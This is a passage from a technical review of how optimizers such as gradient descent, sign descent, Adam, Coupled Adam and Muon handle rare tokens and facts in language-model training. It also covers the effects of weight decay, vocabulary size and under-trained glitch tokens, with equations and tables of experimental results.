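| $\alpha < \tfrac12$ | $d^{\alpha}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $(1/\varepsilon)^{1/(2-4\alpha)}$ |
| $\alpha = \tfrac12$ | $\sqrt d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $d^{(1-\varepsilon)/2}$ |
| $\tfrac12 < \alpha < 1$ | $d^{\alpha}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ |
| $\alpha = 1$ (Zipf's law) | $d^{1-\varepsilon}$ | $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ |
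| $\alpha > 1$ | $(1/\varepsilon)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}$ | $\sqrt{d/\varepsilon}$ |

The square root of $d$ comes from overshooting. To reach the largest target $\pi_1$ within $T$ steps, sign descent needs a step size of about $\pi_1/T$. Most entries have much smaller targets, so they arrive early and then jump back and forth. Kunstner and Bach treat each of these as having a constant error of half a step. A row with nearly $d$ such entries then has a squared error of about $d\,\pi_1^2/(4T^2)$. The initial squared error of a row is $\zeta(2\alpha)\,\pi_1^2$, where $\zeta(2\alpha)$ is the sum of $1/k^{2\alpha}$ over all $k$. Dividing one by the other gives

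$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{d}{4\,\zeta(2\alpha)\,T^2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad T \approx \frac12\sqrt{\frac{d}{\zeta(2\alpha)\,\varepsilon}}$$

Sign descent needs about as many steps at $\alpha = 2$ as under Zipf's law. But gradient descent becomes much faster when $\alpha$ exceeds 1, because it can then remove most of the excess loss without learning the rare tokens. With 50,000 tokens, the model's equations give these numbers of steps to remove 90% of the excess loss.

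| Frequencies | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Zipf's law ($\alpha = 1$) | about 5,500 | about 250 |
| $\alpha = 2$ | about 14 | about 320 |

Sign descent outperforms gradient descent under Zipf's law because so much of the loss comes from rare tokens, but it is not a better optimizer in general. Even under Zipf's law, it scales better only when the goal is to remove more than half of the excess loss, since gradient descent removes the first half quickly by learning the frequent rows.

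For a vocabulary of $d = 10{,}000$ tokens, Kunstner puts the speed-up at 100-fold, or $d/\sqrt d$. But by the model's equations, removing 90% of the excess loss takes about 1,400 steps with gradient descent and 110 with sign descent, only a 12-fold speed-up. Kunstner and Bach found that their laws closely matched training on real token pairs from OpenWebText, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The laws cover squared error and full-dataset steps without momentum, so they don't directly predict the speed-up in a transformer.

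### Small minibatches

Srećković and colleagues present the main challenge to the token-frequency explanation. They trained a transformer with 160 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens of web text, books and code, and tuned each optimizer's step size and momentum for several minibatch sizes. Both optimizers used clipping, and gradient descent used momentum. The table gives the perplexity (*e* to the power of the loss) on new text.

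| Sequences per minibatch | Steps | Gradient descent | Adam | Difference in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 39,700 | 30.76 | 28.77 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 33.08 | 28.20 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 | 2,500 | 65.94 | 29.36 | 0.81 |

The text was equally skewed in all three cases, but Adam's advantage nearly disappeared with small minibatches. With still smaller minibatches and long training, gradient descent did slightly better than Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion weights. Adam's settings may have put it at a disadvantage there. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the best $\beta_2$ rises as minibatches shrink, and found that tuning $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ separately brought Adam's performance closer to gradient descent's on very small minibatches.

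Srećković and colleagues also split the tokens into ten frequency groups. With 1,024 sequences per minibatch, gradient descent did worse than Adam on every group, and the gap was largest for rare tokens. With 64 sequences, it was not particularly worse than Adam on rare tokens. Both optimizers learned frequent tokens faster in every setting. The researchers conclude that imbalance alone is not enough to produce a gap between the optimizers.

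This is consistent with the full-dataset experiments, where gradient descent stalls on rare classes even without sampling noise. Those experiments compare the optimizers after equal numbers of steps, while the table compares minibatch sizes after equal amounts of text. A minibatch of 64 sequences allows 16 times as many steps as one of 1,024, which can hide gradient descent's slow progress per step. In the weighted quadratic, 2,500 steps of gradient descent reduce the error to 1% only for classes up to about rank 540, which make up 60% of the text under Zipf's law. With 39,700 steps, that rises to about rank 8,600, or 85% of the text. These figures are rough because the quadratic ignores noise and momentum.

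If this is right, gradient descent with large minibatches should also catch up to Adam when it gets more steps. Srećković and colleagues found that it improved considerably with longer training. Zhang and colleagues trained a small GPT model for 80 passes over 10 million tokens, and both optimizers brought the training loss close to zero, though gradient descent took longer. After one pass over a billion tokens, gradient descent was still behind. The GPT-2 run also used large minibatches, with as many tokens in each as the largest in the table.

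Small minibatches also take away some of Adam's advantage. The average step of gradient descent doesn't depend on minibatch size, but a noisy gradient often has the wrong sign, and sign descent then takes a full step in the wrong direction. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$ per example, the average sign of a gradient $g$ estimated from $B$ examples is

$$\text{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac B2}\;\frac{g}{\sigma}\right)$$

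The error function erf is nearly linear near zero and levels off at ±1. As long as noise dominates, a minibatch 16 times larger therefore makes sign descent about four times faster per step, but it doesn't speed up gradient descent early in training.

The noise especially harms rare tokens. Whenever a token is missing from a minibatch, the gradient lowers its logit slightly, and sign descent turns this into a full-sized downward step. In Yadav and colleagues' token-frequency model, which had a vocabulary of 10,000, sign descent did worse than gradient descent with minibatches of 64 and 1,024 tokens but better with 32,768. Kar finds that Adam is also biased against rare tokens.

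The two sets of results are therefore compatible. The full-dataset experiments show that gradient descent falls behind on rare classes even without noise, and the small-minibatch experiments show that it can catch up if it takes enough steps. Kunstner and colleagues' broader claim that Adam consistently beats gradient descent under heavy-tailed imbalance does not hold for small minibatches.

### Other sources of Adam's advantage

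Adam can also outperform gradient descent when no class is rare. Zhang and colleagues trained a GPT model on the human genome, using a vocabulary of five symbols that are nearly equally frequent, except for the one that marks unread positions. The final training loss was about 11% higher with gradient descent than with Adam, and Adam did better at every minibatch size. Adam also did better at predicting a chemical property of molecules, a task that has no classes.

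Conversely, gradient descent can outperform Adam on skewed data. On ImageNet-21K, which has 19,167 classes whose sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, a vision transformer reached a 12% lower training loss with gradient descent than with Adam. In most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Adam overtook gradient descent as minibatches grew, but the batch size at which this happened depended on both the data and the network.

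They also repeated Kunstner and colleagues' experiment with a vision transformer on the skewed ImageNet subset. After they modernised the network and clipped the gradients, the difference in training loss fell from 0.183 to 0.012. Rare classes make up so much of this subset that gradient descent could hardly have come this close without learning many of them. Because they made these changes together, we can't tell whether the network or the clipping mattered more.

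Glentis and colleagues tested two kinds of clipping, separately and together. One caps the update for each token's weights in the output layer, and the other caps the update for each layer as a whole. In a language model with 130 million weights, the best validation loss was 4.52 with only the cap per token and 5.06 with only the cap per layer. With both, gradient descent could take much larger steps and reached 3.24, close to Adam's 3.11. At most steps, the caps affected only a few tokens and layers. This fits the idea that a few large gradients limit the step size for everything else, but large gradients in the output layer are only part of the problem.

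Zhang and colleagues tried to find which layers of a GPT model with 50 million weights account for Adam's advantage by using Adam for some layers and gradient descent for the rest. They trained on a billion tokens with large minibatches.

| Layers trained with Adam | Training loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.995 | 0% |
| Normalisation | 3.962 | 11% |
| Embedding | 3.891 | 33% |
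| Output | 3.780 | 69% |
| All three of these | 3.719 | 88% |
| All layers | 3.683 | 100% |

Only the output layer and the embedding have separate weights for each token. A token's embedding gets a gradient only when the token appears in the input, so rare tokens get few updates there too. The large gains from these two layers are what we would expect if token frequency were a major cause of the gap, but they don't prove it, because the experiment did not vary token frequency.

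### Memory and step-size schedules

Adam stores two running averages for every weight, $m$ and $v$. Gradient descent with momentum stores one, and sign descent without momentum stores none. For a network with 7 billion weights in 32-bit precision, the weights take up 28 gigabytes and Adam's averages another 56. Gradient descent with momentum and small minibatches saves half the extra memory but needs many more steps. Srećković and colleagues consider this method useful mainly for small training runs on limited hardware, because large runs spread big minibatches over many processors.

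With a fixed step size, sign descent keeps oscillating around a solution, and Adam can too. Gradient descent takes smaller steps as the gradient shrinks, but dividing by the gradient's size removes this effect. Users of Adam therefore usually lower the step size towards the end of training, as Srećković and colleagues did in their runs. In the bigram model, the best step size for sign descent depends on the total number of steps.

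## How Adam's averaging, weight decay and vocabulary size hold rare tokens back

Adam divides each gradient by its recent size, which lets it learn rare tokens sooner than gradient descent when minibatches are large. With small minibatches, the same division can make the network assign too little probability to rare tokens, no matter how long training lasts. Weight decay and a large vocabulary can also make a network worse at rare tokens, and the average loss barely reflects this.

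### One rare token under Adam

Suppose a token appears exactly once in every $N$ minibatches of $B$ predictions, so its frequency is $\pi = 1/(NB)$. If the network always gives it probability $p$, the gradient for its output bias is $p - 1/B$ in the minibatch where it appears and $p$ in the others. Over $N$ steps, the bias therefore gets one strong upward push and $N - 1$ weak downward pushes. Gradient descent adds these pushes, and they cancel when $p$ equals $\pi$.

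Adam divides each push by $\sqrt v$, where $v$ is the running average of the squared gradient. Kar points out that $v$ jumps at the step where the token appears, so Adam divides the upward push by a number that has just increased. After that, $v$ decays by a factor of about $\beta_2$ per step, so Adam divides the downward pushes by smaller and smaller numbers.

Kar solves this case exactly for Adam without momentum. With $N = 100$, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and $p$ equal to $\pi$, the upward push raises the bias by 4.5 times the step size. The 99 downward pushes that follow lower it by a total of 19.7 times the step size, growing from 0.05 times at the first to 0.5 times at the last. The bias therefore falls even though the probability was right. As $p$ shrinks, the downward pushes shrink with it, while the upward push stays about the same. The upward push and the downward total balance when $p$ is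 about 22% of $\pi$.

Under sign descent, the token's bias would rise by one step and fall by 99 in every cycle, so it would never settle. Kar proves that sign descent keeps lowering the logit of any token that appears in fewer than half of the minibatches. Part of this decline is common to all tokens, so that part doesn't affect the predictions.

### How large the bias is

The size of the bias depends on how long the token stays away compared with how long Adam's average remembers it. The average has a memory of about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, or 20 steps for $\beta_2 = 0.95$. Kar defines

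$$\kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{\pi B}$$

which is the mean number of steps between appearances divided by that memory. In the example, $\kappa$ is 100/20 = 5.

A short calculation gives the balance point for long gaps. If $v$ equals $v_0$ just after an appearance, it has decayed to about $v_0 e^{-\kappa s}$ when a fraction $s$ of the gap has passed. The downward pushes then add up to $Np/\sqrt{v_0}$ times the mean of $e^{\kappa s/2}$ over the gap, and the upward push is close to $1/(B\sqrt{v_0})$. Setting them equal gives

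$$\frac{p}{\pi} = \frac{1}{\int_0^1 e^{\kappa s/2}\,ds} = \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}$$

| $\kappa$ | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability ÷ frequency | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The step size cancels out, so lowering it towards the end of training slows the approach to the balance point but does not remove the bias. For a given token, halving the minibatch has the same effect as doubling $1-\beta_2$. This fits the evidence that the best $\beta_2$ rises as minibatches shrink.

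With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 4,096 predictions per minibatch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 for every token with a frequency below 0.0012%. In the Zipf example with 50,000 tokens, this includes every token beyond about rank 7,200, or 86% of the vocabulary. With half a million predictions per minibatch, as in the GPT-2 run, even the rarest token has a $\kappa$ of about 0.05 and would keep 99% of its probability. Kar therefore expects the bias to matter mostly when minibatches are small, as they often are in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset).

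### Tests of the bias

Real tokens do not appear at regular intervals. In Kar's simulations of a single token, the exact solution was accurate to within 1% when appearances were regular, and adding momentum made little difference. When appearances were random, the bias was much larger once $\kappa$ reached 2. This is because doubling the length of a gap more than doubles the downward push, and random gaps are sometimes far longer than average.

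A model that learns only token frequencies showed the same pattern. With $\beta_2 = 0.99$, tokens with $\kappa$ near 5 ended up with about 3% of the probability they should have had, whereas the formula gives 22%. Tokens with $\kappa$ between about 0.2 and 1 got slightly too much probability, so the formula gets the direction of the error wrong in this range.

Kar also compared optimizers on the artificial language with known probabilities, using 256 predictions per minibatch. The table shows the mean log ratio of predicted probability to frequency for tokens that appear less than once in 20 minibatches, and the divergence from the true probabilities.

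| Optimizer | Log ratio, rare tokens | KL divergence | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | −0.22 | 0.094 | 3.467 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −2.72 | 0.228 | 3.603 |
| Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ | −0.06 | 0.159 | 3.537 |
| AMSGrad, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −0.14 | 0.124 | 3.500 |
| Coupled Adam, $\beta_2 = 0.95$ | −0.18 | 0.124 | 3.499 |

A log ratio of −2.72 means that a typical rare token got about 7% of the probability that would match its frequency. Raising $\beta_2$ to 0.999 brought the ratio within the error that gradient descent shows from incomplete training. Only $\beta_2$ differed between the two Adam runs, so this is strong evidence that the short memory caused the bias.

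The bias does not fully explain why Adam fitted this language less well than gradient descent. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, Adam had no measurable bias, but its divergence was still 70% higher. The step size stayed constant after a brief warm-up, so Adam may have kept oscillating around the solution.

The last two optimizers in the table stop the divisor from shrinking between a token's appearances. AMSGrad divides by the largest value $v$ has reached so far. Coupled Adam replaces each token's $v$ with the average over the whole vocabulary, which any one rare token barely affects. Larger minibatches and training the output biases with gradient descent should also help. All these experiments were small enough to run on an ordinary processor in under two hours, and Kar leaves open whether the bias is measurable in large language models.

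### The shared shift of the embeddings

A language model's output weight vectors, also called output embeddings, tend to drift away from the origin in a common direction. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) traces this drift to Adam. Coupled Adam was originally a remedy for it.

At every position, the gradients for the logits sum to zero over the vocabulary, because the predicted probabilities and the label both sum to one. Under gradient descent, the updates to the output vectors therefore cancel and their mean stays fixed. Adam divides each token's gradient by that token's own $\sqrt v$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that $v$ is roughly proportional to token frequency, so Adam enlarges the updates of rare tokens more, and the updates no longer cancel. In Kar's language model, the mean logit moved to −47 under Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.95$ but stayed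 at zero under gradient descent and Coupled Adam.

This drift does not by itself change any prediction. Adding the same vector $u$ to every token's output weights adds $u \cdot h$ to every logit, and the softmax cancels it:

$$\frac{e^{z_c + u\cdot h}}{\sum_d e^{z_d + u\cdot h}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_d e^{z_d}}$$

Kar shows that the shift has no effect on the rest of training either, as long as the output layer has no weight decay and the model is untied, meaning it has separate embedding tables for input and output. A tied model such as GPT-2 uses one table for both, so the shift also changes the inputs. Rounding errors in low-precision arithmetic can also make the shift affect training. The bias against rare tokens, by contrast, lowers a rare token's logit relative to the others. Subtracting the mean from all output vectors removes the shift but not this bias.

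Coupled Adam removes the shift by giving all tokens' embeddings the same effective step size. The embedding layers therefore lose the separate step sizes that help Adam with rare tokens. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk compared the two optimizers on models with up to 2.6 billion weights.

| Weights | Training tokens | Test loss, Adam | Test loss, Coupled Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 2.433 | 2.448 |
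| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 2.257 | 2.273 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 2.278 | 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 2.131 | 2.129 |

Coupled Adam was slightly worse in the shorter runs and about equal in the longer ones. There was only one run per setting, so the differences of 0.001 and 0.002 mean little. In smaller models, Coupled Adam usually matched or beat Adam even in short runs. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the difference between model sizes to the larger models' minibatches, which were five times as big, so those models took fewer training steps on the same amount of text. Slow learning of rare tokens would produce this pattern, but they don't report losses by token frequency, so we can't tell whether it was the cause.

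The embeddings themselves improved. For the 1.3-billion-weight model in the shorter run, the correlation between embedding similarity and human ratings of word similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.66.

### Weight decay

Weight decay applies the same penalty to a large output vector whether its token is rare or frequent, but a rare token's vector lowers the loss at far fewer positions. Stronger decay should therefore hurt rare tokens more.

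Pinto and colleagues trained two OpenELM models, with 270 million and 3 billion weights, and two Qwen2 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion, on film reviews. They used a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens, five random seeds per setting, and AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The table shows the training losses after 10,000 steps for different weight decay strengths $\lambda$.

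| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.056 | 0.068 |
| Token-balanced loss | 0.066 | 0.070 | 0.078 | 0.090 | 0.163 |

Increasing the weight decay $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.5 raises the average loss by 0.005 nats and the token-balanced loss by 0.024. Pinto and colleagues also compared tokens that occur one to three times with tokens that occur more than 19,683 times. Stronger decay raised the loss on the rare tokens a lot but hardly changed it on the frequent ones. It also slowed the learning of rare tokens more. The results were similar when they tripled the number of reviews.

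The amount of decay in this experiment is not unusual, even though its $\lambda$ is 1 and a common setting is 0.1. AdamW multiplies $\lambda$ by the step size, which is small here, so a weight that received no gradient would shrink by about 22% over the whole run. In Kim's runs, with $\lambda = 0.1$, a step size 12 times as large and at least 14,000 steps, such a weight would shrink by about a third.

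To explain the result, Pinto and colleagues use a model with freely adjustable features, like the one that predicts minority collapse. In their version, which Dang and colleagues introduced, no feature can be negative. With penalties $\lambda_W$ on the weights and $\lambda_H$ on the features, $N$ training positions and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the best solution ignores every token that occurs at most

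$$n_k \le \lambda_W\,\lambda_H\,N^2\,\frac{V-1}{V}$$

times. For a large vocabulary, this is the same threshold at which Hong and Ling found that the weights of small classes merge. Doubling both penalties quadruples the count below which the model ignores a token. Among tokens above the threshold, the loss is higher for rarer tokens, and it also rises faster as the penalties grow. As with merged weights, longer training would not remove these effects.

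The networks probably still predicted most rare tokens correctly, but with less confidence. Their token-balanced loss of 0.163 is probably too low for them to have ignored many tokens, since fewer than 2% of the vocabulary could have had a loss as high as 10 nats.

The experiment's main weakness is that it measured loss on reviews the networks had almost memorised. Weight decay is used partly to prevent such memorisation, so it could raise the training loss on rare tokens and still lower the loss on new text. Pinto and colleagues did test image classifiers on new data. When they trained a small network on a skewed version of CIFAR-10, with 91 to 5,000 images per class, stronger weight decay reduced test accuracy most on the rare classes. With equal class sizes, strong decay lowered accuracy about evenly across classes. They also cite evidence that weight decay lowers the final training loss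 of large language models that see their text only once, but its effect on rare tokens in such models remains unknown.

Weight decay did not worsen Adam's bias against rare tokens in Kar's language model. The mean log ratio was −2.25 with a $\lambda$ of 0.1 on the weight matrices and −2.72 without decay.

### Vocabulary size

The people who build a language model also choose how many tokens are in its vocabulary. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most common pair of neighbouring tokens into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. Common words get their own tokens early, while a rare word stays split into pieces it shares with other words unless the vocabulary is large enough to give it a token too.

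Kim trained the same network with vocabularies from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. With 24,000 tokens, nearly all of the 2,500 most frequent words already had their own token, so the larger vocabularies mostly added rare ones. The table shows the loss on new text, in nats, for the smallest and largest vocabularies.

| Network and training text | 2,500 most frequent words | 20,000 rarest words | All text |
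|---|---|---|---|
| 85 million weights, 10 billion tokens | 4.07 → 3.98 | 11.18 → 13.40 | 3.18 → 3.14 |
| 85 million weights, 30 billion tokens | 3.85 → 3.74 | 10.20 → 11.79 | 2.99 → 2.94 |
| 450 million weights, 10 billion tokens | 3.77 → 3.68 | 9.69 → 12.76 | 2.99 → 2.89 |

The largest vocabulary lowered the loss on frequent words by about 0.1 nats and raised the loss on rare words by 1.6 to 3.1 nats. The average loss still fell because frequent words account for about three quarters of it.

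The unpredictability of rare words probably can't explain this rise. Kim adds up the losses on the pieces of a word, so a perfect model would have almost the same loss on that word with any vocabulary. The increase would therefore be excess loss, provided that the 20,000 rarest words are the same in every run. If each vocabulary has its own list, the list for the largest vocabulary would contain rarer words, which would account for part of the increase.

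A shortage of examples is a plausible cause. A word that shares its pieces with other words benefits from their examples, whereas a new token starts with only its own. Tripling the training text reduced the rise from 2.2 to 1.6 nats, which fits this explanation. The bigger network, trained on the smaller amount of text, had the largest rise.

Enlarging the network while keeping the vocabulary fixed does not have this drawback. Kim compared published models from the Pythia and OLMo-2 families, using a separate list of word frequencies. Going from 1 billion to 7 billion weights lowered the loss on frequent words by 0.46 nats in Pythia and 0.40 in OLMo-2, but it lowered the loss on the 10,000 rarest words in the list by only 0.06 and 0.08.

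Standard benchmarks reveal little of the harm to rare words. In the benchmarks Kim examined, the 2,500 most frequent words make up 72% to 78% of the text, and average scores rose with vocabulary size. In machine translation, however, earlier work found that results were worse when token frequencies were more uneven. Kim suggests this is because the usual translation score penalises every missing word, so errors on a few rare words can lower it sharply.

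A vocabulary can grow without adding ever rarer words. SuperBPE, a variant of byte-pair encoding, allows merges across spaces once the vocabulary has reached a set size, so later tokens can be common phrases. Kim finds that this gives a less skewed token distribution than ordinary byte-pair encoding with the same vocabulary size. In published tests with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the best SuperBPE variant averaged 43.8% across benchmarks, against 39.8% for the ordinary method. Those averages do not show whether the model learned rare words better.

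### Tokens almost absent from training

Some tokens hardly occur in the model's training text. A tokenizer is often trained on a smaller, different collection of text than the model, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's data can be almost absent from the model's. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Rumbelow and Watkins gave the first systematic account of such "glitch tokens" in 2023, when they found tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly.

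Land and Bartolo (2024) showed in *Fishing for Magikarp* how to detect these tokens from a model's weights. A token that never occurs in training is never the correct next token, so the gradient only pushes its output vector away from other tokens' features. The output vectors of all such tokens drift in a similar direction, so they resemble those of tokens known to be unused. In a model with untied embeddings, an absent token's input embedding gets no gradient, and weight decay shrinks it towards zero. In OLMo, whose training data is public, these signs correlated with how often a token had appeared in training, across the whole range of frequencies.

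To check whether a suspected token was under-trained, Land and Bartolo used prompts that normally lead a model to repeat a given token with high probability. They counted the token as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1% with every prompt. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary met this criterion. They tested only the most suspicious 2% or so of each vocabulary, so the counts below are minimums.

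| Model | Origin of the tokenizer | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Same data as the model | 50,277 | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | Taken from GPT-NeoX | 50,280 | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Made for GPT-2 | 50,257 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | Taken from GPT-2 | 50,400 | 200 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Extended from an OpenAI tokenizer | 151,646 | 2,450 |

OLMo and GPT-NeoX have nearly the same vocabulary, but OLMo has 18 times as many confirmed under-trained tokens. Land and Bartolo conclude that, apart from vocabulary size, the mismatch between the tokenizer's training data and the model's matters most. A single document can create such tokens. Several long ones in StarCoder2, a code model, came from one file with very long variable names made of placeholder text. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the intermediate tokens from its merges, so GPT-2's vocabulary contains " TheNitrome", left over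 from building " TheNitromeFan".

Half of the vocabulary in Kar's language model never occurred in the training text. These tokens ended up with a typical probability of about one in a million under gradient descent and one in a trillion under Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.95$. A very low probability is correct for the training text, but it makes a token nearly impossible to produce if a user later asks for it.

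No optimizer can make up for missing examples, so the remedies begin with the tokenizer. Land and Bartolo recommend building it from text that represents the model's training data, preparing the two sets of text in the same way, and checking for under-trained tokens after a small test run. *MUTANT* (2025), a method for building multilingual tokenizers, uses multi-word tokens for the last 10% of the vocabulary. A model with 1 billion weights had far fewer under-trained tokens with this tokenizer than with an ordinary byte-pair encoding tokenizer of similar size.

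Recent models still have trouble with many tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten open models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4, could repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Each model failed at least one test on between 11.9% and 19.5% of its tokens. This criterion is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, since a model can use a token correctly without being able to spell it. Mistral-7B, which has the smallest vocabulary at 32,000 tokens, had the highest failure rate. Llama 3.1 failed on 17.2% of tokens with 8 billion weights and on 12.4% with 70 billion, although both versions have the same vocabulary. These failures therefore depend on the network as well as on the choice of tokens.

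Many of the failing tokens work once the model receives the same string in smaller pieces. In an example from Tang and colleagues, one model interpreted "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, as a game about building forts until a space split the word in two. Their method searches for the best way to split each failing token and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It repaired 85% of these tokens on average. Undoing the tokenizer's last merge repaired only 38% to 44% in the three models where they tried it, so the choice of pieces matters. On passages containing failing tokens, the new splits lowered the loss per byte by 8.4% on average.

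## How Muon balances learning across frequencies

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, evens out step sizes along whole directions of a weight matrix, whereas Adam does so for individual weights. Networks usually spread what they learn about an item over many weights, so the two optimizers can treat a rare item quite differently.

### Singular values and Muon's update

A matrix turns input vectors into output vectors. Every matrix $B$ has a set of perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ that it maps to perpendicular output directions $u_1, u_2, \dots$, stretching each by a factor $s_i \ge 0$. These factors are the singular values. If all the direction vectors have length one, the matrix is the sum

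$$B = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each term $u_i v_i^\top$ is itself a matrix, which maps $v_i$ to $u_i$ and every perpendicular input to zero.

For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G$, a step of Muon has three parts:

1. Add the new gradient to a fading sum of the earlier ones, $B \leftarrow \mu B + G$, with $\mu$ commonly 0.95.
2. Replace every nonzero singular value of $B$ with one. The result is the orthogonal factor $O = \sum_i u_i v_i^\top$.
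3. Update the weights, $W \leftarrow W - \eta\,O$.

The second part makes this a spectral update. Theorists often drop the momentum and study the rest, called spectral descent, as a simplified model of Muon, much as sign descent is a simplified model of Adam.

Computing the singular values exactly at every step would be slow. Implementations approximate $O$ with about five Newton–Schulz iterations, which need only matrix multiplications. The simplest version scales $B$ down until no singular value exceeds one, calls the result $X$, and repeats

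$$X \leftarrow \tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X$$

This leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value $s$ into $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, which is closer to one. Five iterations bring a singular value of 0.5 almost to one but raise 0.01 only to 0.08. The approximation is therefore worst for the smallest singular values, which are likely to correspond to rare items. Other coefficients make small values grow faster.

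### A frequent fact and a rare one

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, explain Muon's effect on rare items by treating weight matrices as associative memories. A fact is a pair of vectors, such as a key $e_s$ for "the capital of France" and a value $e_o$ for "Paris". The matrix

$$W = \sum_i e_{o_i} e_{s_i}^\top$$

stores a list of facts. If the keys are perpendicular and have length one, multiplying $W$ by a key returns the matching value. Work on editing the facts in language models suggests that this is a good approximation of what some of their layers do.

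Suppose that 99% of the examples are about the capital of France and 1% about the capital of Italy, and that the loss is half the squared error. If $W$ starts at zero, the negative gradient is

$$0.99\,e_{o_1}e_{s_1}^\top + 0.01\,e_{o_2}e_{s_2}^\top$$

When the two keys are perpendicular to each other, and so are the two values, the gradient's singular values are 0.99 and 0.01. Gradient descent therefore takes a step 99 times as large for Paris as for Rome. Muon sets both singular values to one, so both facts get a step of the same size.

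Sign descent would also give them the same step if each fact had a weight of its own. The two methods differ when the facts share weights. Let France's key and value both be $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, and Italy's both $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$. The negative gradient and the two updates are then

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.50 & 0.49\\ 0.49 & 0.50\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{sign descent: }\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

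Multiplying the sign-descent update by Italy's key gives zero, so this step doesn't move the matrix's output for Italy toward Rome. With small steps, sign descent starts learning Rome only when the error on Paris has fallen to about 1% of the error on Rome. Muon's update maps each key to its own value from the start.

Muon can't separate every fact in this way. Facts with similar keys share singular directions, and the number of these directions is at most the matrix's smaller dimension, which is 768 in GPT-2 Small. Muon also enlarges directions that contain only sampling noise, because a small singular value looks the same whether it comes from noise or from a rare fact.

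### Which layers gain from Muon

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of a transformer benefit from Muon by training a model with 160 million weights on web text, using Muon for some weight matrices and Adam for the rest. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens a position draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately with an input and an output matrix. The table shows the validation loss after 10,000 steps.

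| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.924 | 0% |
| Query and key | 3.893 | 9% |
| Value and attention output | 3.764 | 45% |
| Feed-forward input | 3.717 | 58% |
| Feed-forward output | 3.702 | 62% |
| Value, attention output and both feed-forward | 3.586 | 94% |
| All of these | 3.565 | 100% |

The gains overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Switching the query and key matrices to Muon helped only a fifth as much as switching the value and attention output matrices, though the two pairs have the same number of weights. The matrices that gained most are the ones earlier research identified as the model's stores of facts, which supports the associative-memory account. The pattern was the same in a model with 700 million weights.

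In all these runs, Adam also trained the token embeddings and the output layer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in the first version of the paper that Muon's original implementation also uses Adam for these layers. Muon's advantage over Adam therefore comes from the other layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues traced Adam's advantage over gradient descent largely to the embedding and output layers.

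### The biography task

The validation loss does not show whether the gain came from rare facts. Wang and colleagues tested this with invented biographies and questions about them, such as where a person was born or which company they worked for. One person had 196,608 question-answer pairs in the training data, and each of the 16,384 rarest people had six. Between these extremes, the number of pairs per person halved each time the number of people doubled, so the frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law. The rarest group made up about 6% of the data.

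The table gives the percentage of answers for which the model got the first token right, after 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps.

| Pairs per person | Muon, 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | Adam, 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 85.4 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 31.2 | 93.6 | 100.0 |
| 24 | 38.6 | 96.4 | 100.0 | 14.6 | 29.8 | 89.0 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 32.0 | 97.6 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 26.4 |

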